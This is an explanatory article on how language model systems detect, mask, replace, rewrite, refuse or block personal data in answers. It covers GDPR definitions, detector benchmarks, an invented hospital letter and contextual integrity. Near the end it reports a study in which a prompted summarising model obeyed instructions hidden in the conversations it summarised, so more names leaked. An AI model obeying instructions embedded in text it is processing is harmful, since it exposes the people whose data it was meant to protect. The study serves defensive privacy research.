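# Redacting versus refusing when model outputs contain personal data

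## What personal data can appear in an answer, and how can a system respond?

Large language models, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, often write about real people. This is often appropriate. For example, a user who asks for a letter to a landlord wants the landlord's name in it. Other answers would reveal someone's address, illness or debts to a reader who has no business knowing them, and whoever runs the system has to decide how to handle those answers. The system can deliver the answer anyway, or redact it by removing or altering the personal parts and delivering the rest. Alternatively, the model can refuse, or separate software can block the whole answer. Redaction saves most of the text but may leave the person recognisable, while refusing and blocking disclose less but leave the user without an answer.

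### What counts as personal data

The term "personal data" comes from European law, chiefly the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) of 2016. It means any information relating to an identified or identifiable living person. The European Commission's *Data protection explained* adds that separate pieces of information count if together they can identify someone. The information need not be secret or embarrassing. *What is personal data?*, by the EDPB, the board of European data protection regulators, includes school grades, test results and browsing history among its examples.

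Article 9 of the GDPR, formally *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), gives special categories of personal data stricter protection by prohibiting their processing unless an exception such as explicit consent or medical care applies. These categories cover health, sex life, sexual orientation, racial or ethnic origin, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs and trade union membership, along with genetic data and biometric data used to identify someone. Bank details are not a special category.

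Engineers and Americans more often use the term PII, personally identifiable information. In software, this usually means a fixed list of categories. OpenAI's Privacy Filter, a small published model that finds and masks PII, has eight labels: people's names, addresses, e-mail addresses, phone numbers, web addresses, dates, account numbers, and secrets such as passwords. It has no label for diagnoses, jobs or religion. Some official definitions are broader. The glossary entry *PII*, from NIST, the American standards agency, includes a definition that covers medical, educational, financial and employment information "linked or linkable" to an individual. An archived US government page, *Personally Identifiable Information (PII)*, calls for a case-by-case assessment of whether someone can be identified.

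A press release shows how much the list and the European definition can differ. In May 2020 the EU's anti-fraud office, OLAF, announced that it had uncovered a fraud involving a research grant. OLAF named nobody, but it mentioned a promising young Greek scientist, "her" network of researchers, a grant of around €1.1 million from the European Research Council's executive agency, and a father who worked at the Greek university concerned. A German journalist identified the scientist. In 2022 the EU's General Court held that the release contained no personal data, because the journalist had needed outside knowledge to identify her.

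The Court of Justice of the European Union overturned that in its *Judgment of the Court (Sixth Chamber) of 7 March 2024*. Indirect identification means identifying someone with the help of extra information, and it does not matter who holds that information. People in her field could have recognised her from the combined details, and a stranger could have identified her by going through some 70 projects on the funding agency's website. She did not have to prove that anyone had actually identified her. When the case went back, the General Court ordered the Commission to pay her €50,000, partly for OLAF's breaches of the presumption of innocence and of neutrality (Wahl, 2025, *General Court Orders Compensation for Damage Caused by OLAF Press Release*).

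A filter with OpenAI's eight labels would probably have passed the release almost untouched. Her nationality, her age group, her father's employer and the size of the grant are all quasi-identifiers, which don't identify a person individually but did in combination. Under the Court's test, identification that would take a disproportionate amount of time, cost and labour does not count. But the test also considers the technology available at the time, so a chatbot that can search the web at little cost ought to bring more text within the definition of personal data. That definition looks stable for now. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that EU governments agreed in October 2026 to keep it in their negotiating position on a proposed reform of the GDPR, though the negotiations are still to come.

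### How personal data gets into an answer

The most common way for personal data to enter an answer is through the user's own prompt. For example, a user pastes in an e-mail thread and asks for a summary, and the summary repeats the names. The user already knows them, so masking them in the answer hides nothing from the user. But the prompt has also given the names to the company that runs the model. According to *LLM-Redactor* (Agyemang, Kponyo and colleagues, 2026), a comparison of ways to protect prompts, the provider may log the prompt for debugging, retain it under its policies, use it to improve its models or hand it over in response to legal process.

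Personal data can also reach an answer through retrieval. Many business systems search a store of documents and give the model the passages they find before it answers; others let the model call tools such as a calendar, a mailbox or a web search. Here the organisation already holds the data, but the user may not have access to it. An employee with no right to open a colleague's personnel file could get its contents by asking the system about that colleague. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, warns of this leak and describes two remedies: redacting documents before they enter the store, or restricting what each role can search.

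Saved memory, where an assistant keeps notes on what a user said in earlier chats, can expose personal data when someone other than that user reads the answer. A colleague might see it on a shared account. The assistant might also add a detail from last month's conversation about a friend's divorce to an e-mail, though the friend took part in neither the conversation nor the e-mail.

With training data, the original audience may have been a handful of people who read an old web page, and the new one is anybody who asks the right question. Privacy International's *Large language models and data protection* describes developers scraping text indiscriminately from the web, and models later repeating personal data from it or from what users typed. (How often models do this, and whether filters catch it, is a subject of its own.)

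The model may also infer something that no document contains. For example, a user might paste an anonymous post and ask where its author lives, and the model may be able to tell from the spelling, a bus route and a remark about the weather. The answer shows the user a connection between the post and the town that perhaps only the author knew before, and the provider now has that connection on its servers. Such clues are hard for software to find. Agyemang and colleagues give the example of a finance chief whose wife works at the competitor, a phrase with no name or number for a detector to match.

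Invention differs from the other cases because nobody knows the "fact" beforehand. A model asked about a real accountant may produce a conviction that never happened, which misleads the reader and damages the accountant's reputation. A filter that looks for names will react the same way whether or not the conviction is real, and one that compares the answer with actual records will find no match and let it through. The false statement presumably still counts as personal data, because the Court of Justice of the European Union reads "any information" to include opinions and assessments, and accuracy is a principle of the GDPR.

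### The responses

Delivering an answer unchanged requires no special mechanism, but a system can still monitor what it delivers. Bedrock Guardrails, AWS's filtering service for language models, has a setting that leaves the text unchanged and reports what the filter detected.

Masking replaces each detected item with a blank or a label. The same AWS service uses standard tags such as [NAME-1], according to AWS. Numbered tags let a reader or a model follow who did what in a text about [PERSON_1] and [PERSON_2], which they cannot do if both are labelled [PERSON]. How much useful information masking removes depends on what the labels cover. In a demonstration by OpenAI, the filter masks a product's launch date in an e-mail confirming it, which removes the e-mail's only news even though no private person is involved.

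Replacement substitutes an invented but realistic value for the real one, so the text still reads naturally. Either method can be reversible if the software keeps a key. Agyemang and colleagues built a redactor that holds its key only in working memory and restores the original values when the answer returns. If the program crashes, the key is lost and the answer stays masked. They prefer this outcome because a key saved on disk would be a worse leak.

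Rewriting rephrases the passage to reveal less about the person, for example by replacing an exact age with "a man in his forties". In principle, it can handle the case of the finance chief and his wife, but it requires a language model and may damage the content. In LLM-Redactor, a small model on the user's own machine rephrases the passage, and the software discards the result if fewer than 70% of the key technical terms remain.

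The last two responses, refusal and blocking, withhold information. In a refusal, the model itself can decline one part of a request and answer the rest. In blocking, software outside the model stops the whole prompt or answer, typically with a stock message. Products often let the customer mix methods. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces new capabilities to safely build generative AI applications* (2025) describes options to mask or block personal data in both prompts and answers. *PII, PHI Masking*, from LiteLLM, which makes a gateway between applications and models, shows how to mask credit card numbers while blocking any request that contains a medical licence number.

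A system set to mask personal data can also end up blocking requests, even though no one chose that. LiteLLM's *Bedrock Guardrails* explains that the gateway cannot rewrite the text of an attached document, so it blocks the request if the policy would mask something in that document. It also blocks requests containing a PDF that the filter cannot scan, unless the customer switches that check off.

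### Before the model, inside it, or after it

A system can act on the text before the model receives it, train the model to handle personal data with care, or check the answer after the model has written it. The same response, such as redacting or refusing, has different effects at each point.

Only input filtering can keep personal data from the provider. Once a prompt has reached an outside company's servers, filtering the answer can change what the user reads but can't affect the copy the company received. LiteLLM therefore recommends input filtering to strip PII "before it leaves your boundary". Whether this works depends on the set-up. One of the gateway's modes checks the prompt while the model is already processing it and holds back the answer until the check finishes. This can block the answer, but the provider already has the prompt. A detector that runs in another company's cloud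 also receives the unredacted text, whereas OpenAI's filter can run on the user's own machine. Any personal data the detector misses still reaches the provider, so the protection is limited by the detector's recall, the share of the personal data present that it finds.

Input filtering can't remove memorised, inferred or invented data, because none of it appears in the prompt. Training can help by teaching a model to decline requests for a private person's address, or to leave an irrelevant illness out of a summary. A trained model can take account of a request's wording and purpose, whereas a filter has only its labels. However, the model is less predictable than a rule, and a user may persuade it to disclose the data. Checking the output covers personal data from every source, including the prompt, and for anything the model produces unprompted, it is the last chance to act before the user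 reads it.

That last check is difficult in practice because chatbots usually stream their answers, sending words to the screen as the model produces them. A phone number may arrive in pieces, and its first few digits look like any other digits, so the software has to hold the pieces until it can recognise the number and mask it. In the default mode described in AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content*, the service buffers one or more chunks of the answer and scans them before release, which adds some delay. The alternative mode sends chunks immediately and scans them in the background. It can cut off the rest of an answer but does not support masking, because the words to be masked may already be on the screen.

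LiteLLM is stricter by default. It withholds the entire answer until one scan is complete, then sends it all at once. Customers who find the wait too long can stream the text and scan it at the end, which the company describes as "detect-and-log, not prevention".

### One hospital letter, several ways

Take an invented case. A hospital runs an assistant on an outside company's model. Dr Okafor, a family doctor, has written to ask about a patient, and a ward clerk asks the assistant for a reply. The assistant looks up the record and drafts this:

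> Dear Dr Okafor, Marta Lindqvist (born 14 March 1971) is on Ward 7B, where we are treating her for Erdheim-Chester disease. Please arrange a heart scan within six weeks of her discharge.

If the system delivers the letter unchanged, Dr Okafor can find the patient and book the scan. But if the clerk picks the wrong address, a stranger learns the patient's name and that they have a disease most family doctors will never see. The diagnosis is special category data, and the ward probably is too, because under recital 35 of the GDPR (in the copy hosted by UODO, Poland's data protection office), health data includes information collected while providing care.

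A filter that masks names and dates produces this:

> Dear [PERSON_1], [PERSON_2] (born [DATE_1]) is on Ward 7B, where we are treating her for Erdheim-Chester disease. Please arrange a heart scan within six weeks of her discharge.

This may be the worst version of all. The doctor cannot tell which patient it concerns, and anyone who works on Ward 7B can. The filter has masked the doctor's own name as well. Suppose the hospital adds labels for wards and diagnoses:

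> Dear [PERSON_1], [PERSON_2] (born [DATE_1]) is on [WARD_1], where we are treating her for [DIAGNOSIS_1]. Please arrange a heart scan within six weeks of her discharge.

A stranger now learns that some woman in a hospital needs a heart scan. So does Dr Okafor.

With replacement, the letter looks normal again:

> Dear Dr Okafor, Helen Marsh (born 2 June 1968) is on Ward 4A, where we are treating her for Erdheim-Chester disease. Please arrange a heart scan within six weeks of her discharge.

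The danger is that the doctor has no sign that anything is wrong and may go looking for Helen Marsh. The text would suit a training course or a software test, where nobody will act on it. It still contains the real diagnosis, because a false one would make the letter medically wrong, and that diagnosis is a strong clue to the patient's identity.

Rewriting gives up precision openly:

> Dear Dr Okafor, one of your patients, a woman in her fifties, is in our care with a rare disorder. She will need a heart scan within six weeks of her discharge.

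Dr Okafor knows enough to ring the hospital but not to book anything. Someone who received the letter by mistake would learn little, unless they knew a woman of that age who had just gone into hospital.

A refusal might read:

> I can't put a patient's details in an outgoing message. I can draft a reply asking Dr Okafor to ring the ward.

The clerk has something to send and the doctor has to wait. A block offers less:

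> The privacy filter stopped this response.

The clerk now doesn't get even the harmless sentence about the scan, can't tell which words were the problem, and will quite likely type the letter by hand with every detail in it.

In all of these versions, the assistant has already sent Marta Lindqvist's record to the outside company. The hospital could instead replace her name, date of birth and ward with placeholders on its own computers before sending the record, then restore the originals when the model's draft comes back. Dr Okafor would still receive the first letter word for word. The company would have received only a diagnosis and placeholders, which are no use to a doctor but enough for the model to write the letter.

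## How accurately can software find personal data in text?

Replacing Marta Lindqvist's details with placeholders protects her only if the hospital's software finds all of them, and a filter that checks answers must also find the personal data in them. Detection results vary widely across published tests. One detector scores 0.96 out of 1 on one test and about 0.5 on another. Much of that gap comes from differences in the kind of text and in what the testers counted as personal data.

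### Four kinds of detector

The simplest detector is a pattern, usually a regular expression or "regex", that describes the shape of a string. The pattern for an e-mail address, for example, is some characters, an @ sign, a domain name and an ending of at least two letters. A pattern can also check the neighbouring text. *Redacting Personal Data* (Yashwant, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) uses one that masks an American postcode only when it follows a two-letter state code, so it masks the number in "TN 38103" but not a five-digit part number.

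Software can check some numbers with arithmetic. For payment cards, it uses the Luhn checksum. It doubles every second digit, counting from the right, subtracts 9 from any result above 9, and adds everything up. The total for a valid card number is a multiple of ten. Only one random number in ten passes, so the check rules out most order numbers and tracking codes that look like card numbers. Patterns are fast and easy to inspect, but they can't find an unfamiliar name, because names have no fixed format.

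Developers train a named-entity recognition model on text in which annotators have marked the names of people, places and organisations. The model then labels each word of a new text. In "Hi, I'm John Doe", it should label "John" as the beginning of a person's name, "Doe" as its continuation, and the other words as outside any name.

Microsoft Presidio, a widely used open-source tool, runs a text through a series of recognisers. Some use patterns to find card numbers, e-mail addresses and similar data, while others use spaCy, a general language-processing library, to find people's names. Each recogniser returns the type of data, its position and a confidence score. Presidio drops findings below a minimum score, and a second component masks the rest. According to *Hardening x402* (2026), which uses Presidio to clean payment data, a pattern match gets 0.85 or 1.0 depending on its checksum,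 so a score of 0.85 doesn't mean that the match is right 85% of the time.

Token classifiers also label each token (a word or part of a word) in a text, but their developers train them specifically on personal data. The classifiers use labels such as "account number" or "private address", and can learn to leave a museum's address unlabeled.

Finally, a developer can ask a large language model to list the personal data in a text. Ordinary software then searches the text for each string the model returns, to find where the masks go. *REDACT* (Vats, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) located findings this way because the positions that models give are unreliable. If the model corrects a misspelt name in its list, the search fails and the original stays in the text. The model can instead write out the whole text again with masks in place, but it may change something else. Either way, a developer can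 add "anything that shows a person's religion" to the instruction without training anything, but a large model is slow.

### Precision, recall and F1

Testers compare a detector's findings with labels that people or other models have already put on the text. Three formulas summarise the comparison:

- recall = TP / (TP + FN)
- precision = TP / (TP + FP)
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

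TP (true positives) is the number of pieces of personal data the detector found, FN (false negatives) is the number it missed, and FP (false positives) is the number of harmless items it flagged. Suppose a letter contains ten pieces of personal data and a detector flags twelve items, nine of them correctly. Its recall is 9/10 (0.90), its precision is 9/12 (0.75), and its F1 is 0.82.

F1 is low whenever precision or recall is low. A detector that flagged every word would have perfect recall, but in a text where 2% of the words are personal, its F1 would be about 0.04. F1 also weights misses and false alarms equally, which is odd for privacy because a miss exposes somebody, while a false alarm only hides a harmless word.

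Measured accuracy depends heavily on what counts as a match. If a detector masks "12 3rd" and leaves "St.", it has found two of three tokens but not the exact address. Vats and colleagues scored Privacy Filter both ways on the same texts. It scored 0.512 when any overlap with the right kind of data counted, and 0.171 when the boundaries had to match exactly.

Recall also covers only the types of data that somebody labelled. A recall of 0.98 means the detector found 98% of the labelled items, which usually don't include clues like the one about the finance chief's wife.

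### Inside OpenAI's Privacy Filter

OpenAI built its filter, released in April 2026, from a small language model that writes text one token at a time, according to the model card (OpenAI, 2026). The developers replaced the part that picks the next word with one that picks a label, and they let the model use the words after a token as well as those before it. In each layer, the model can use up to 128 tokens on either side of a given token. The filter has 1.5 billion parameters, of which 50 million are active at once.

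The filter detects eight categories of personal data and assigns each token one of 33 classes. Each category has four classes, which mark the beginning, inside or end of an item, or an item that is a single token long. The remaining class is for ordinary text. In "Ben Morgan lives at 12 3rd St.", the filter should label "Ben" as the beginning of a person's name and "Morgan" as the end. It should label "12", "3rd" and "St." as the beginning, inside and end of an address.

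Choosing the most likely class for each token separately can produce an invalid sequence. In an invented example, the model gives "Ben" a probability of 0.7 for "beginning of a person", 0.2 for "single-token person" and 0.1 for ordinary text. It gives "Morgan" 0.5 for ordinary text and 0.45 for "end of a person". Choosing the most likely class for each token would mark the beginning of a name but no end. The filter's decoder rules out such sequences and scores each remaining sequence as a whole. Treating "Ben Morgan" as one name scores 0.7 × 0.45 = 0.315, while treating only "Ben" as a name scores 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. The decoder therefore masks the full name, even though ordinary text was the most likely class for "Morgan". It uses the Viterbi algorithm, which finds the best sequence without trying every one.

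Users can shift the balance between recall and precision at this stage by adjusting six settings, which raise or lower the score for moves such as starting a mask, continuing one or staying in ordinary text. Making it easier to start and continue masking catches more personal data but also more harmless words. Adjusting the settings works much like changing a threshold and doesn't require retraining, unlike adding a category such as diagnoses.

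### One filter, many scores

On PII-Masking-300k, a large set of synthetic texts in six European languages, OpenAI measured a token F1 of 0.960 for the filter, with precision of 0.940 and recall of 0.980. OpenAI advertises this score and a corrected one of 0.974. Both exclude any category in the dataset for which the filter has no label. For the corrected score, a GPT-5.4 model reviewed items that the filter had flagged but the dataset had not, and found about 10,000 that looked like missing labels. Human reviewers checked 100 of the model's decisions and agreed with all of them. The same method was less reliable for items that the dataset labelled and the filter missed, so OpenAI did not correct those. The correction could therefore raise precision but barely change recall.

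The filter did much worse on SPY, a synthetic set of medical consultations and legal questions, with a token F1 of 0.545. SPY labels only information about the person asking the question, so a filter loses precision if it also masks the name of the asker's doctor, which most people would want masked. SPY also has unusual account numbers, which lowered recall. After training on 1% of SPY's training texts, the filter reached 0.879, and after 10% it reached 0.962. Such a small sample can't have taught it much about medicine or law, so I think most of the low first score came from a mismatch between what the filter masks and what SPY labels.

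Fine-tuning worked less well in Uppala's *OpenAI Privacy Filter* (2026), which ran the filter on 32 datasets and also trained a different model, XLM-RoBERTa, on SPY's medical texts. That model's score stayed at 0.477 even with all 3,592 training examples. Part of the difference may be that Uppala stopped after three passes through the data, whereas OpenAI got its best result with a tenth of SPY on the 39th pass.

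The table shows how much the filter's scores vary before any extra training. For these rows, OpenAI counted tokens and Uppala counted exact matches, which are harder to get.

| Texts | Tested by | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PII-Masking-300k | OpenAI | 0.940 | 0.980 | 0.960 |
| AI4Privacy, a related synthetic set | Uppala | 0.862 | 0.849 | 0.855 |
| Customer support, English | Uppala | 0.462 | 0.841 | 0.596 |
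| Financial documents, English | Uppala | 0.638 | 0.490 | 0.554 |
| SPY, medical and legal | OpenAI | 0.414 | 0.795 | 0.545 |
| SPY, medical only | Uppala | 0.324 | 0.818 | 0.464 |

In most of these tests, the filter wrongly masks text more often than it misses personal data. The exception is the financial documents, where it found formatted items such as account numbers but missed employers' names and descriptions of benefits in running text. Dates are a common source of false positives. In *Locale-Conditioned Few-Shot Prompting Mitigates Demonstration Regurgitation in On-Device PII Substitution* (2026), they made up 44.5% of the filter's false positives on a small set of templates that comes with the model.

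The filter also depends heavily on clues in the text. OpenAI tested it on short English examples with a clue before the personal data ("This is my home landline number: 442 222 47571"), with the clue after it, and with no clue. Overall recall was 0.863 with the clue before, 0.705 with the clue after and 0.584 without one. Recall for e-mail addresses hardly fell, since the @ sign identifies them. For phone numbers, it fell from 0.919 with the clue before to 0.318 without one. The filter did poorly on addresses in all three cases, finding only 41% of them even when the clue came first.

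Personal data in a chatbot's reply can be hard to detect because the clue is often in the user's question. If a user asks for a colleague's home number and the model replies with eleven digits, an output filter that receives only the reply must classify the digits without that context. OpenAI wrote conversations in which a user says that "marigold" will stand for an account number and gives the number much later. The filter it tested missed the number more often when it came further from the explanation. Unusual formatting can also make personal data harder to detect.

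Results by language depend on the test. Across the six languages of PII-Masking-300k, F1 ranged only from 0.914 in Dutch to 0.934 in English. On a second synthetic set with 13 more languages, it ranged from 0.758 in Hausa to 0.933 in Portuguese, with Arabic at 0.878 and Russian at 0.895. Uppala's scores for names in encyclopaedic text were far lower in languages with similar scripts to those two, at 0.04 in Persian and 0.03 in Ukrainian. This may be partly by design, because OpenAI trained the filter to look for private people and encyclopaedias mostly cover public figures. But the same is true of English encyclopaedic text, where the filter scored 0.40. Before using the filter for Persian or Ukrainian, it is worth testing it on the texts it will have to process.

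Vats and colleagues compared different kinds of detector on 1,000 synthetic records in 25 languages. Presidio scored an F1 of 0.195, GLiNER (a small model whose categories are specified in plain words) 0.320, and Privacy Filter 0.512. Two prompted language models did best, GPT-4.1 with 0.597 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 with 0.636. Presidio was at a disadvantage because the test had 51 types of data and Presidio, according to *PIIBench* (2026), covers 18.

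The kinds of items Presidio missed are more worrying than the total. It found 7% of the most sensitive items, which include health, religion, sexual orientation and dates of birth, while Claude found 77%. It also found only 2% of partial mentions such as "J. Smith", against 84% for Claude. The language models' advantage may be smaller on real text, because synthetic records tend to state a person's religion or illness plainly. Privacy Filter found 57% of the sensitive group, but much of that came from its broad labels for account and identity numbers, and religion remained difficult.

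### Longer and messier documents

Most of these datasets consist of short invented texts with a handful of identifiers each. *REDACTIONBENCH* (Brynjólfsson, Jayakrishnan and colleagues, 2026) presents a harder test built from 200 documents, including prescriptions, leases, jury summonses and server logs. About half began as real documents, to which the team added invented details. The median document has 108 labelled items, compared with three to seven in three popular synthetic sets.

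The team divided the labelled items into two groups. A detector must mask the mandatory ones, such as passwords, whatever the setting. Whether to mask the contextual ones depends on who will read the document, so the detector may mask them or leave them. The score, called the R-Score, is roughly:

R-Score = share of each mandatory item masked, added up / (number of mandatory items + penalties for partly masked contextual items + penalties for false alarms)

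Suppose a document has ten mandatory items. A detector masks eight completely, half of a ninth, and two harmless phrases. Its score is 8.5 / (10 + 2), or 0.71. Contextual items don't lower its score if it masks them cleanly or not at all. A false alarm that covers all the text between two items counts double.

That imaginary detector is as good as the best real one. Brynjólfsson and colleagues tested 35 model entries, two of which were identical files. Claude Opus 4.6 came first with a mean of 0.71, followed by GPT-5.4 with 0.66. Both used tools to edit the document as a file, which worked better than asking for the personal data directly. Privacy Filter scored 0.58, close to some models hundreds of times its size, and the best GLiNER model scored 0.47. On a subset of 48 documents that people had also marked up, the leading models did slightly better than the pooled human answers. These were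 leading models in early 2026, and later ones may well do better.

Scores varied widely between documents. Claude's median document scored 0.78, but a fifth of its documents scored 0.45 or less. It averaged 0.86 on financial documents and 0.44 on logs. Privacy Filter averaged 0.78 on legal documents and 0.23 on logs, so a company that tested it on contracts would greatly overestimate how well it would handle server records.

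### When a detector scores 100%

Yashwant and colleagues reported much better results with much simpler tools. They compared four designs for removing personal data from CVs before a language model turns them into structured profiles. All four were given the applicant's name in advance and searched for it directly. The first added only pattern matching, and the second added Presidio. The third, a hybrid, used Presidio to find names and pattern matching to find most other personal data. The fourth, a "fast hybrid", replaced Presidio with spaCy's name recogniser alone.

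The test used 100 synthetic CVs, each with nine scored pieces of personal data. The pattern-based design caught 800 of the 900 pieces, or 88.9%. It missed the name of the person giving a reference in every CV, because that name was not known in advance and had no fixed format. The other three designs caught all 900. None of the four masked any of the 600 skills, employers and places that the team wanted to keep.

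Speed was a poor reason to rely on patterns alone. Pattern matching took a median of 0.2 milliseconds per CV, the fast hybrid 13.5 and Presidio 37.6, while the language model that received the text took about nine seconds.

The 100% result is weak evidence of accuracy on other text. The CVs shared one layout and averaged 523 characters. The generator used ten first names, ten surnames and five names for the references. Since every design already had the applicant's name, the name recogniser had only five different names to find unaided, each about 20 times and always in the same place. A detector that finds 55% of names would still find all five about one time in 20. The team had also adjusted the designs to this kind of text. For example, spaCy labelled the "jack" in "pallet jack" as a person, so they wrote a list of words to ignore. Yashwant and colleagues warn against generalising from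 the result and expect misses on real documents.

Language models trained as redactors also lose accuracy on unfamiliar text. In *PRvL*, Garza, Kotal and colleagues (2025) trained several to reproduce a text with the personal data masked. On text from the training dataset, the best reached a recall of 0.98, but so did a much smaller named-entity model. On an outside English dataset, recall fell to between 0.69 and 0.78 for the four models they tested. The language models did much better in Spanish and Italian, with recall between 0.88 and 0.99. Garza and colleagues conclude that these redactors generalise well, which fits the Spanish and Italian results better than the English ones.

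A model that rewrites the text to mask personal data can also make mistakes that a labelling model can't. In one example, it changed "Thank you for your interest" to address a masked name, though the original contained no name. Without training, the open models often failed to produce a masked text at all.

### Which names software misses

Names are among the hardest items to detect. In Uppala's tests, Privacy Filter averaged an F1 score of 0.78 on e-mail addresses and 0.40 on people's names. *Behind the Mask* (2022) found that Presidio and services from AWS and Google missed some groups' names more often than others', with larger gaps by race than by gender.

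Language models also fail to recognise some kinds of personal data. Pham, Kairouz and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Really Recognize Your Name?*, collected about 12,000 real names that differ by one letter from a place, organisation, syndrome, mineral or bacterium. For example, the surname "Adomite" is one letter away from the mineral adamite. They put each name into short passages that could be about either a person or a thing, such as one about finding traces of Adomite at a work site.

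Most of the 12 language models found more than 95% of common American first names in these passages. They found between 59% and 87% of the unusual names. They most often missed names that resembled minerals, of which GPT-5 found only 12%. The models were also inconsistent, catching a name in one passage and missing it in another. The passages are deliberately difficult, and human volunteers recognised only about two thirds of a sample of the names. Still, a person with an unusual name such as Adomite gets less protection from these systems than a person with a common one, and probably has no way of knowing.

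A prompted model can also treat the text it is checking as instructions. Pham and colleagues recreated part of Clio, a system that Anthropic uses to summarise conversations with its Claude models without identifying the users. They wrote conversations in which a user asks the chatbot for a paraphrase that keeps an unusual name unchanged. The summariser often followed this instruction too, and the share of summaries that leaked the name rose from 3.9% to 18.2%.

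### Why masking and blocking fail differently

The same detector can be poor at masking and excellent at blocking. Suppose an answer contains n identifiers and the detector finds each one independently with probability r, its recall. The detector finds all of them with probability rⁿ, so masking lets at least one through with probability 1 − rⁿ. A system that blocks the answer after any detection fails only if the detector misses every identifier, which has probability (1 − r)ⁿ.

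If a detector has recall of 0.9 and an answer contains one identifier, masking and blocking both fail 10% of the time. With five identifiers, masking leaks at least one in 41% of answers, while blocking lets through only 0.001% of answers. With 20 identifiers, masking leaks at least one in 88% of answers. To mask all five identifiers in 95% of answers, a detector would need recall of about 0.99. When masking fails, it usually still hides most of the identifiers, whereas a failed block delivers the answer with all of them.

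For harmless answers, though, masking does less damage than blocking. Suppose the detector wrongly flags one ordinary word in 1,000. In a 300-word answer, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰, or about 26%, so blocking would withhold roughly a quarter of harmless answers of that length. Masking would hide an average of 0.3 words in each, which many readers wouldn't notice. Current detectors may have a higher error rate than one word in 1,000. On Uppala's customer-support texts, more than half of what Privacy Filter flagged didn't match the labels.

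The independence assumption is false, because a detector that performs poorly on a document's language or layout will tend to miss several identifiers in it, as the gap between contracts and server logs suggests. Suppose recall is 0.98 in four answers out of five and 0.58 in the fifth, which still averages 0.9. With five identifiers per answer, masking now leaks something in 26% of answers instead of 41%, because the misses fall in fewer answers. Blocking lets through 0.26%, which is still low but about 260 times the earlier figure. In the extreme case, where the detector finds everything in 90% of answers and nothing in the rest, masking and blocking both fail 10% of the time. False alarms also cluster. If a detector keeps mistaking the same product for a person, the errors are concentrated in answers about that product, and blocking stops fewer than 26% of harmless answers.

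A detector therefore needs different settings for masking and blocking. For masking, it makes sense to accept more false alarms for higher recall. For blocking, precision matters more, and the system can also require a second detection before it blocks an answer. Under the original assumptions, requiring a second detection reduces the share of harmless answers blocked from 26% to about 4%, and still lets through fewer than one in 2,000 answers with five identifiers. But an answer whose only personal data is a home address would nearly always get through.

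## How can a system judge whether a disclosure is appropriate?

A detector can identify personal data, but whether a particular reader should see it depends on who the reader is and why they want it. For example, even a perfect detector would mask Dr Okafor's name in a letter to Dr Okafor. Research on when disclosure is appropriate usually starts from contextual integrity, a theory of privacy by Helen Nissenbaum, an information scientist at Cornell Tech.

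### Norms and the five parameters

Nissenbaum (2004), in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity*, developed the theory to explain why public surveillance can be wrong. A street camera records only what any passer-by could see, so people who equate privacy with secrecy have little ground to object to it. Nissenbaum argued that every setting has norms about which information belongs there and where it may go next. Zimmer (2005), in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity (Part 2)*, gives the example that in a medical setting it is appropriate for patients to share details of their physical condition, but not their salary.

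On this view, privacy is the appropriate flow of personal information. A tenant who shows a landlord proof of income gives up no privacy, because landlords normally expect to see it. To compare a flow with the norms, Nissenbaum (2019), in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, requires five parameters:

- the subject, whom the information is about
- the sender
- the recipient
- the type of information
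- the transmission principle, which is the condition on the flow, such as "with the subject's consent", "in confidence" or "required by law"

A description of a disclosure identifies the people involved by their roles, such as doctor, landlord or friend. The description is ambiguous if it leaves out a parameter, such as the recipient. For example, "A hospital shared a patient's diagnosis" could describe a routine referral or a privacy breach.

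The norms come from areas of social life such as healthcare, education or friendship, each with its own roles, activities and purposes. Some are set by law and others are only habits, and they vary between cultures and over time. People often notice a norm when somebody breaks it, such as when their friend tells others about their troubled marriage.

### One diagnosis, three recipients

Marta Lindqvist's diagnosis shows how the parameters work. In each row below, she is the subject, the hospital is the sender and the information is that she has Erdheim-Chester disease. The verdicts are what most people would probably expect.

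| Recipient | Transmission principle | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Her family doctor | In confidence, for her treatment | Disclose the diagnosis |
| Her employer | As proof that she needs sick leave | Trim: confirm that she can't work and until when |
| A company selling a drug for the disease | In return for payment | Withhold everything, including that she is a patient |

Changing only the transmission principle can change whether a disclosure is appropriate. If she asks the hospital to explain her illness to her employer so that it can adapt her job, the diagnosis belongs in the letter. A filter with a "diagnosis" label would treat all four cases the same way.

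### Testing a new practice

The hospital's assistant also creates a flow that older norms don't cover, because it sends her record to an outside company that runs the model. The parameter that has changed is the recipient, since this company has no role in her care. Nissenbaum treats a breach of an established norm as a violation at first sight, but because stopping there would rule out every beneficial new practice, she then compares the new practice with the old one. She looks first at who gains and who loses, then at ethical and political values such as fairness and autonomy, and finally at the purposes of the setting.

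In the hospital example, the clerk saves time, while the patient bears most of the risk of a leak and may have had no say. Disclosure can also undermine the purposes of healthcare, because patients who fear that their information will reach the wrong people may lie to their doctors or stay away, which endangers their own health and sometimes other people's. Replacing the patient's name with a placeholder before sending the record would address much of this concern. The purposes of healthcare can also favor disclosure against a patient's wishes, as when a doctor reports an infectious disease to public health officials.

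The test favors established norms by default, on the ground that they reflect a settled compromise between interests. Nissenbaum concedes that critics may find this naive, since some practices survive only because they suit the powerful.

### Putting the check in a prompt

To apply the theory in software, developers usually have a model extract the parameters of each flow, compare them with norms, and then disclose, trim or withhold the information. Two early benchmarks showed why models needed this help. GPT-4 inappropriately revealed private information 39% of the time in ConfAIde, according to *CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025). PrivacyLens, from 2024, tests actions as well as answers to questions. It gives a model tools such as e-mail and measures how often the final message contains something it shouldn't.

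*Privacy in Action* (2025) introduced PrivacyChecker, which fits the whole procedure into one prompt. The model lists every flow with its five parameters, marks each one "allow" or "withhold" with a reason, and applies any extra rules the operator has written, such as keeping phone numbers private. Then it writes the message. In an example from Microsoft's *Reducing Privacy leaks in AI*, the model replies to an e-mail thread that contains a CV and a Social Security number, sharing the CV but leaving out the number.

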